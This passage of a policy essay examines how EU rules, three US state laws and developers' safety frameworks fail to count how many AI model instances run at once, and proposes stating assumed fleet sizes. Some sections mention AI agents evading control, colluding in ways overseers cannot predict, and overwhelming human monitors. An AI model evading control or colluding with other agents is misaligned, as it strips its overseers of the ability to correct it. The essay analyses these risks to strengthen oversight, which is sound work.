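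The EU AI Act's introductory recitals give the reasoning. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach". Another recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows thresholds to account for how many users a model may affect.

Reach is a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty or manipulative model could harm, but it can be very different from the number of instances. If 10,000 businesses each used one instance for an hour a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 417 instances would be running at any moment. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents on one internal platform, and none of them needs a registered business user. "Scalability" comes closer to the size of a fleet, but it describes the model rather than how many instances are running.

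According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's rules apply only to models on the EU market, and exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. A company could apparently run a very large internal research fleet of an unreleased model without taking on the Act's duties for it.

Independent experts prepared the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

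Signatories have to analyse possible sources of risk, and the Code's list of these includes "scalability (e.g. enabling high-volume data processing, rapid inference, or parallelisation)". Running many instances of a model side by side is a form of parallelisation. The list also includes the number of users, "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems", and a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. A signatory that considered only one isolated agent would ignore several of these items.

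In risk assessments, the Code generally uses "model" to mean "all model versions that, in aggregate, constitute the systemic risk(s)". This stops a developer from assessing a well-protected version while ignoring an unprotected one that its staff use. But the definition combines versions, not instances, so a thousand copies of one version could still count as a single item.

Several other provisions could bring in the number of instances if a developer chose to use them:

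- A signatory must set trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, and can define them by "inference compute", the computing power the model uses while working. A tenfold increase in the fleet could then trigger a test.
- Evaluators must match the way the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding. If the product runs 20 subagents, a test of one agent alone would be hard to defend.
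- Before release, the developer must report to the EU's AI Office how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. Growth of the fleet beyond a certain size would be an obvious condition to state.

The Code also requires adequate computing power for "parallel execution" of evaluations. That could mean running many separate tests at once to save time, so it doesn't necessarily require developers to test agents working together.

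Elsewhere, the Code does give numbers. It describes the outside attackers that a developer must guard against as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. It would be no harder to describe an AI workforce by the number of instances, the time they have and their budget.

The Commission thinks the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents, but calls its views on regulating them preliminary. It has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

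### A "single incident" in three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on how much computing power the developer uses to run a model.

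The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from "a single incident involving a frontier model". The model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

This resembles an outcome threshold, but for harm instead of progress. California defines a frontier model by its training, so all instances of one model are presumably the same "frontier model". If a thousand instances attacked a power grid together, the attack could count as a single incident.

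The law's definitions do not specify where one incident ends and another begins, so it is unclear how they apply to harm that builds up from many small acts. Suppose 100,000 instances each steal $20,000, for a total of $2 billion. One coordinated campaign of this size could meet the definition, but if the instances act separately for different criminals, each theft is probably its own incident and falls far below $1 billion.

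The number of instances may also affect whether human oversight is "meaningful", since a person who supervises 3,000 agents can hardly know what each one is doing. California does not specify how many agents one person can supervise before oversight stops being meaningful.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. "Extensively" is ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's "large-scale", because it could refer to the number of instances, the number of staff or the importance of the work.

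Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The developer could include how many instances of a model it runs, but the law doesn't require it, and that number could grow tenfold between summaries.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must list the languages the model supports, its intended uses and its release date, among other things, but it need not say how many instances the developer expects to run. Running more instances doesn't modify a model, so that alone would not require a new report.

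California's law may affect the counting of instances mostly indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer whose framework includes a cost-bounded threshold must legally follow it, but if the framework covers only one instance at a time, the law does not clearly require anything broader. Developers who make a material change to their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they still decide most of what their thresholds count.

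New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along similar lines. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same phrase about extensive internal use.

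New York requires somewhat more explanation from developers than California does. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. The state office responsible for the Act must also approve any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use. The office could use these powers to press for more information about fleets, but the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use do not mention the number of instances.

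Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds. The earlier Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same "single incident" phrase and the same provision for confidential summaries on internal use. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement in a form that a state agency prescribes, which could be a convenient place to ask about fleet size.

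The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent audit, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists in its summary of the final bill. Under the Senate text, auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

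If a company's framework has special rules for "large-scale" use, an auditor could therefore ask how many instances the company runs. The auditor would have much less reason to ask when the framework never mentions scale, even if the company had gone from 1,000 agents to 100,000 since the last audit.

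## Proposals to state the assumed number of instances

Auditors and regulators mostly hold developers to their own frameworks, so the simplest way to bring the number of instances into safety assessments would be for developers to state it in those frameworks. Nobody appears to have proposed this explicitly, but critics have identified most of the gaps that a stated number would help to fill. Some of them propose close substitutes, such as reporting what a company spends on running AI systems that do research, or limiting how fast agents can start new agents.

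### The gaps that critics identify

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the 2025 frameworks of five developers and found that most of their capability thresholds were qualitative. It found a quantitative threshold at Anthropic, for faster scaling, and another at OpenAI, for full automation of AI research. Both figures describe the pace of progress, so neither depends on how many instances produce it.

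The institute also lists a numerical limit at xAI, whose models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry from an internal set. If a model behaved the same way in public use, it could answer almost 50,000 of a million such questions and stay within the limit.

Critics also object that developers test agents one at a time. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls current safety methods "pointwise" because they "govern how one instance responds to one input". Models that each behave well can still cause harm together. Many developers don't publish tests of even one complete agent, with its tools and subagents. Only four of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) have a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

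In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most direct case that the number of agents matters. They argue that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator assembles a financial report that no member could have produced alone. They think the intelligence of such a group may grow with the number of agents and how densely they interact, given enough computing power. Citing Hammond and colleagues (2025), they also warn that agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that people might not be able to predict by studying each agent separately.

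If they are right, a test result is incomplete unless it is reported with the size of the group and how its agents are connected. A group of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs that could exchange messages, but only 999 if one agent is the coordinator and the others may communicate only with it. This is still a hypothesis about future networks of agents. Giving the same problem to larger and larger groups, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, would be a good way to test it.

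Critics also object that public rules and reports neglect internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models may also have fewer safety filters and more access to sensitive systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both touch on internal use but don't specify what developers should disclose about it.

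### Low scores for risk modelling

A stated number would be most useful in a risk model, which sets out the steps by which an AI model could lead to harm. An assessor could use the number to estimate how often each step would succeed across all instances. However, most published frameworks contain little risk modelling.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten developers between 4% and 29%. No developer published scores for the probability or severity of its scenarios. The developers' broader scores were also low.

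| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes a hypothetical developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Even this developer would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, so companies can't solve the problem just by copying each other.

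Meta did best on risk modelling because it published concrete scenarios. In one, AI breaks into a fully patched corporate network and completes the whole attack without human help. Adding a number of instances and a budget to a scenario like this would be easy, and much easier than adding them to a threshold that refers only to "severe" harm.

The reviewers scored only whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice works, and they deliberately chose an aspirational standard. They also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had no limit on the cost of AI labour.

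### Reporting what runs inside a company

Charnock and colleagues considered having companies disclose "the total number of internal deployments active at any one time", but left this out of their main list. It seems to be the closest anyone has come to proposing a declared count. They don't say what counts as one deployment here, so it could be one instance or a whole fleet. They gave the idea lower priority than disclosing which tasks the models do, how much autonomy they have and how the company monitors them. That ranking is sensible if a company can report only a few things, since a count of agents is hard to interpret without knowing what the company lets them do.

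One proposal is for developers to report, among other things, what share of internal inference (the computing power used to run models inside the company) goes to models that do sensitive work such as AI research. This share can stay the same while the amount of computing power those models use grows. For example, if a company's internal inference grows tenfold and 60% of it still goes to those models, they use ten times as much computing power, but the company still reports 60%.

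*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, none of which counts instances. The closest is a breakdown of computing power by activity, with internal inference as one category. Outsiders could use this to estimate the number of instances if they also knew how much computing power each one uses.

Another of their metrics, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power, is easier to calculate but less informative about fleets. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers, $3 billion on computing power for research and nothing else, so the figure is 75%. If it spends another $1 billion on computing power to run 10,000 AI researchers at $100,000 each, the figure rises only to 80%. A larger training run could have the same effect.

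Delaney and colleagues suggest a better measure for this purpose, which is spending on inference for AI research compared with researchers' salaries. In the notation used earlier, a fleet of N instances costs Nc a year and S researchers cost Sw, so the reported ratio would be

r = Nc/Sw

Anthropic's replacement condition limits the same ratio to 5, but for a hypothetical fleet that could do all the staff's work, whereas the reported ratio would describe the company's actual fleet. If a company had 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and reported a ratio of 0.5, it would be spending $500 million on instances. At $100,000 per instance, that is the equivalent of 5,000 running full-time. The ratio would also show how much further the company could expand its fleet before reaching the cost limit in its own threshold.

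### Limits that would reopen an assessment

Reporting a number doesn't commit a company to acting on it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how far AI has automated their research, but neither has proposed a value at which those measures would trigger limits.

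Delaney and colleagues propose that when a change significantly invalidates a safety case for internal use, the developer should produce a comprehensive update within 14 days. They also propose that the developer report every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

Running more instances could invalidate a safety case, for instance by giving monitors more activity to watch than the case allows for. But their procedure starts with a check of whether the system is riskier than anything the developer has released publicly, because it is more capable, has weaker safeguards or comes from a new kind of training. The number of instances is not among these reasons, so a developer that ran 100,000 internal instances of a model it had already released, with the same safeguards, could apparently skip the update. Adding "runs at a much larger scale than we last assessed"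 to the reasons would close this gap.

Any such proposal would also have to specify how much growth triggers a review. A fleet that grows from 1,000 instances to a million would be reviewed three times if the rule required a review at every tenfold increase, and about ten times if it required one at every doubling. If a fleet doubled every three months, the tenfold rule would allow about ten months between reviews, so quarterly reports would show the growth sooner.

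Tomašev and colleagues would limit how fast the number of agents grows instead of the total. They propose automatic restrictions when an agent creates new agents too quickly, when agents take too much of the available computing power, or when success rates on tests suddenly jump. The system could then quarantine the agents and impose strict quotas. A limit on the rate can work early. If an agent starts 20 others and each new agent starts 20 more, there are 8,420 new agents after three rounds. The proposal concerns artificial markets in which agents trade with each other, but a developer could apply the same limit to the agents it runs internally.

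Other proposals would restrict automated research without counting agents. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies wait some period, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would limit how capable each AI researcher is, but a company could still run a million of them. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes thresholds for particular research activities. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources into spreading AI applications or making automated research safer.

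Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting research to what the people responsible for it understand. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, possibly the work of hundreds of agents running at once, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. If those people didn't understand the research well enough, work on it would stop until they did.

This avoids having to decide how many agents contributed, but the size of the fleet still affects what a fixed number of audits can achieve. Suppose agents produce 1,000 pieces of research a month, people fail to understand 5% of them, and auditors examine ten. The auditors have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that people failed to understand. If the fleet produces 10,000 pieces, the chance is about the same, but the number that people fail to understand rises from 50 to 500.

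Any specific limit may measure the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. This is a good reason not to ban a particular number of instances, but a weaker objection to using a number only to reopen an assessment, because setting it slightly too low would lead to an unnecessary review.

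The remaining option is to replace instance counts with cost-bounded or outcome thresholds, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do for AI research. These thresholds avoid an arbitrary number, but stating one alongside them would let outsiders check how many instances the developer assumed when it judged whether its models met the threshold.

### Rewriting a per-instance threshold

The first section's invented example of a per-instance threshold was "The model can finish, alone, any task that takes one of our junior engineers a week." The version below, also invented, illustrates what a fuller statement could include. It assumes that a junior engineer costs $6,000 a week and that an instance costs $100,000 a year, or about $11 an hour.

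> **Illustration.** The model meets this threshold if a group of up to 20 instances, counting every subagent, can finish any task that takes one of our junior engineers a week. The group must finish within 24 hours and cost no more than $6,000, including failed attempts. Its members may divide the work and share files and messages, but they get no human help after the initial instructions. Our assessment assumes that at most 500 such groups run at once and that they cannot communicate with each other. We will reassess before we run more than 500 groups at once or let groups communicate, and if the cost of an instance halves.

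The first paragraph of the illustration defines the test. Twenty instances working for 24 hours would cost about $5,500, so the group can use nearly all its time without exceeding the budget. A developer could afford this test, since 30 tasks would cost at most $180,000. Thirty successes on randomly chosen tasks would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the model could do about 90% of such tasks, though they wouldn't prove that it could do "any" task.

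The second paragraph covers how the company uses the model. With 500 groups, the fleet has 10,000 instances and costs about $1 billion a year if it runs continuously. If every group could finish a junior engineer's week of work each day, the fleet would do as much work as 3,500 junior engineers, which readers could not have inferred from the original sentence.

Adding a 501st isolated group wouldn't change what any one group could do, so the limit of 500 is not part of the test. The company's safeguards may still depend on that limit, since people who can investigate the alarms from 500 groups may not keep up with those from 5,000. Letting the groups communicate, however, could turn 500 groups of 20 instances into one group of 10,000, which the test did not cover.

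### Objections to a stated number

Instances can differ greatly in speed and in how long they run, so two deployments with the same number of instances may do very different amounts of work. A company can account for most of this difference by stating total computing power or tokens per day alongside the number and speed of instances. No unit stays valid for long, though, because better efficiency can reduce the computing power an activity needs, as Chan and colleagues note. If a new model does the same work with half the computing power, a company can double its output without exceeding a fixed limit on computing power. The stated figures should therefore apply to one model at one level of efficiency, and the company should reopen the assessment after a large change in either.

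Subagents make any count somewhat arbitrary, since a Claude Code session with 20 subagents could count as one instance or 21. But a counting rule can still be useful if the company applies it in both testing and deployment. If the test allowed 20 subagents, the assessment covers a product that starts 20, but not one that starts 200. Companies need to track subagents anyway if they want to stop them. Tomašev and colleagues say that overseers must be able to trace every process an agent has delegated, because stopping only the original agent might leave the rest running.

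Companies also have commercial reasons to keep these figures private. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of computing power as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company visibly moved computing power into internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Both groups suggest giving detailed figures confidentially to governments or trusted outsiders. Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing totals for the whole industry, though if a total covered only three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

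Anthropic has already published a count of the agents on one internal platform, which weakens this objection. A company could also publish the largest number of instances its assessment covers without revealing how many it runs. It would have to show that many more instances were safe if it chose a number far above its real plans, and it would soon need another assessment if it chose a low one. Outsiders would still need to check that the company stayed below its stated number. Charnock and colleagues concede that such reports are hard to verify, but METR's work inside four companies suggests that an independent assessor could get the necessary access.

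A stated number of instances stops being a limit once someone steals the model's weights or the developer releases them. At the illustrative price, a thief with $1 million could run ten instances for a year or 520 for a week. Assessments for theft and open release should therefore start from what an attacker could afford, not from what the developer plans to run. For open weights, the developer has to do this before release, since it can't recall the model if chips become cheaper. For a closed model, the developer could state in the safety case that the case no longer holds if the weights leave the company's control. These measures don't limit a thief, but they prevent a developer from using the small number of instances it runs itself as evidence that a stolen or freely available model would be safe.

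Outcome thresholds avoid most of these difficulties, but they may detect a danger too late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that a small change in a metric could accompany a large change in the pace of research. If AI does 90% of a company's research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research is ten times as fast as it was without AI. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the automated share rises only to 95%, but the speedup doubles to twentyfold.

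A company can act earlier by forecasting outcomes, as Anthropic did in November. But outsiders can check the number of instances more easily than a forecast, and that number can change before outcomes do. It would work best as an early trigger alongside an outcome threshold. A company whose number of instances had quadrupled in three months would then have to reassess, even if its models were still improving at their usual pace.
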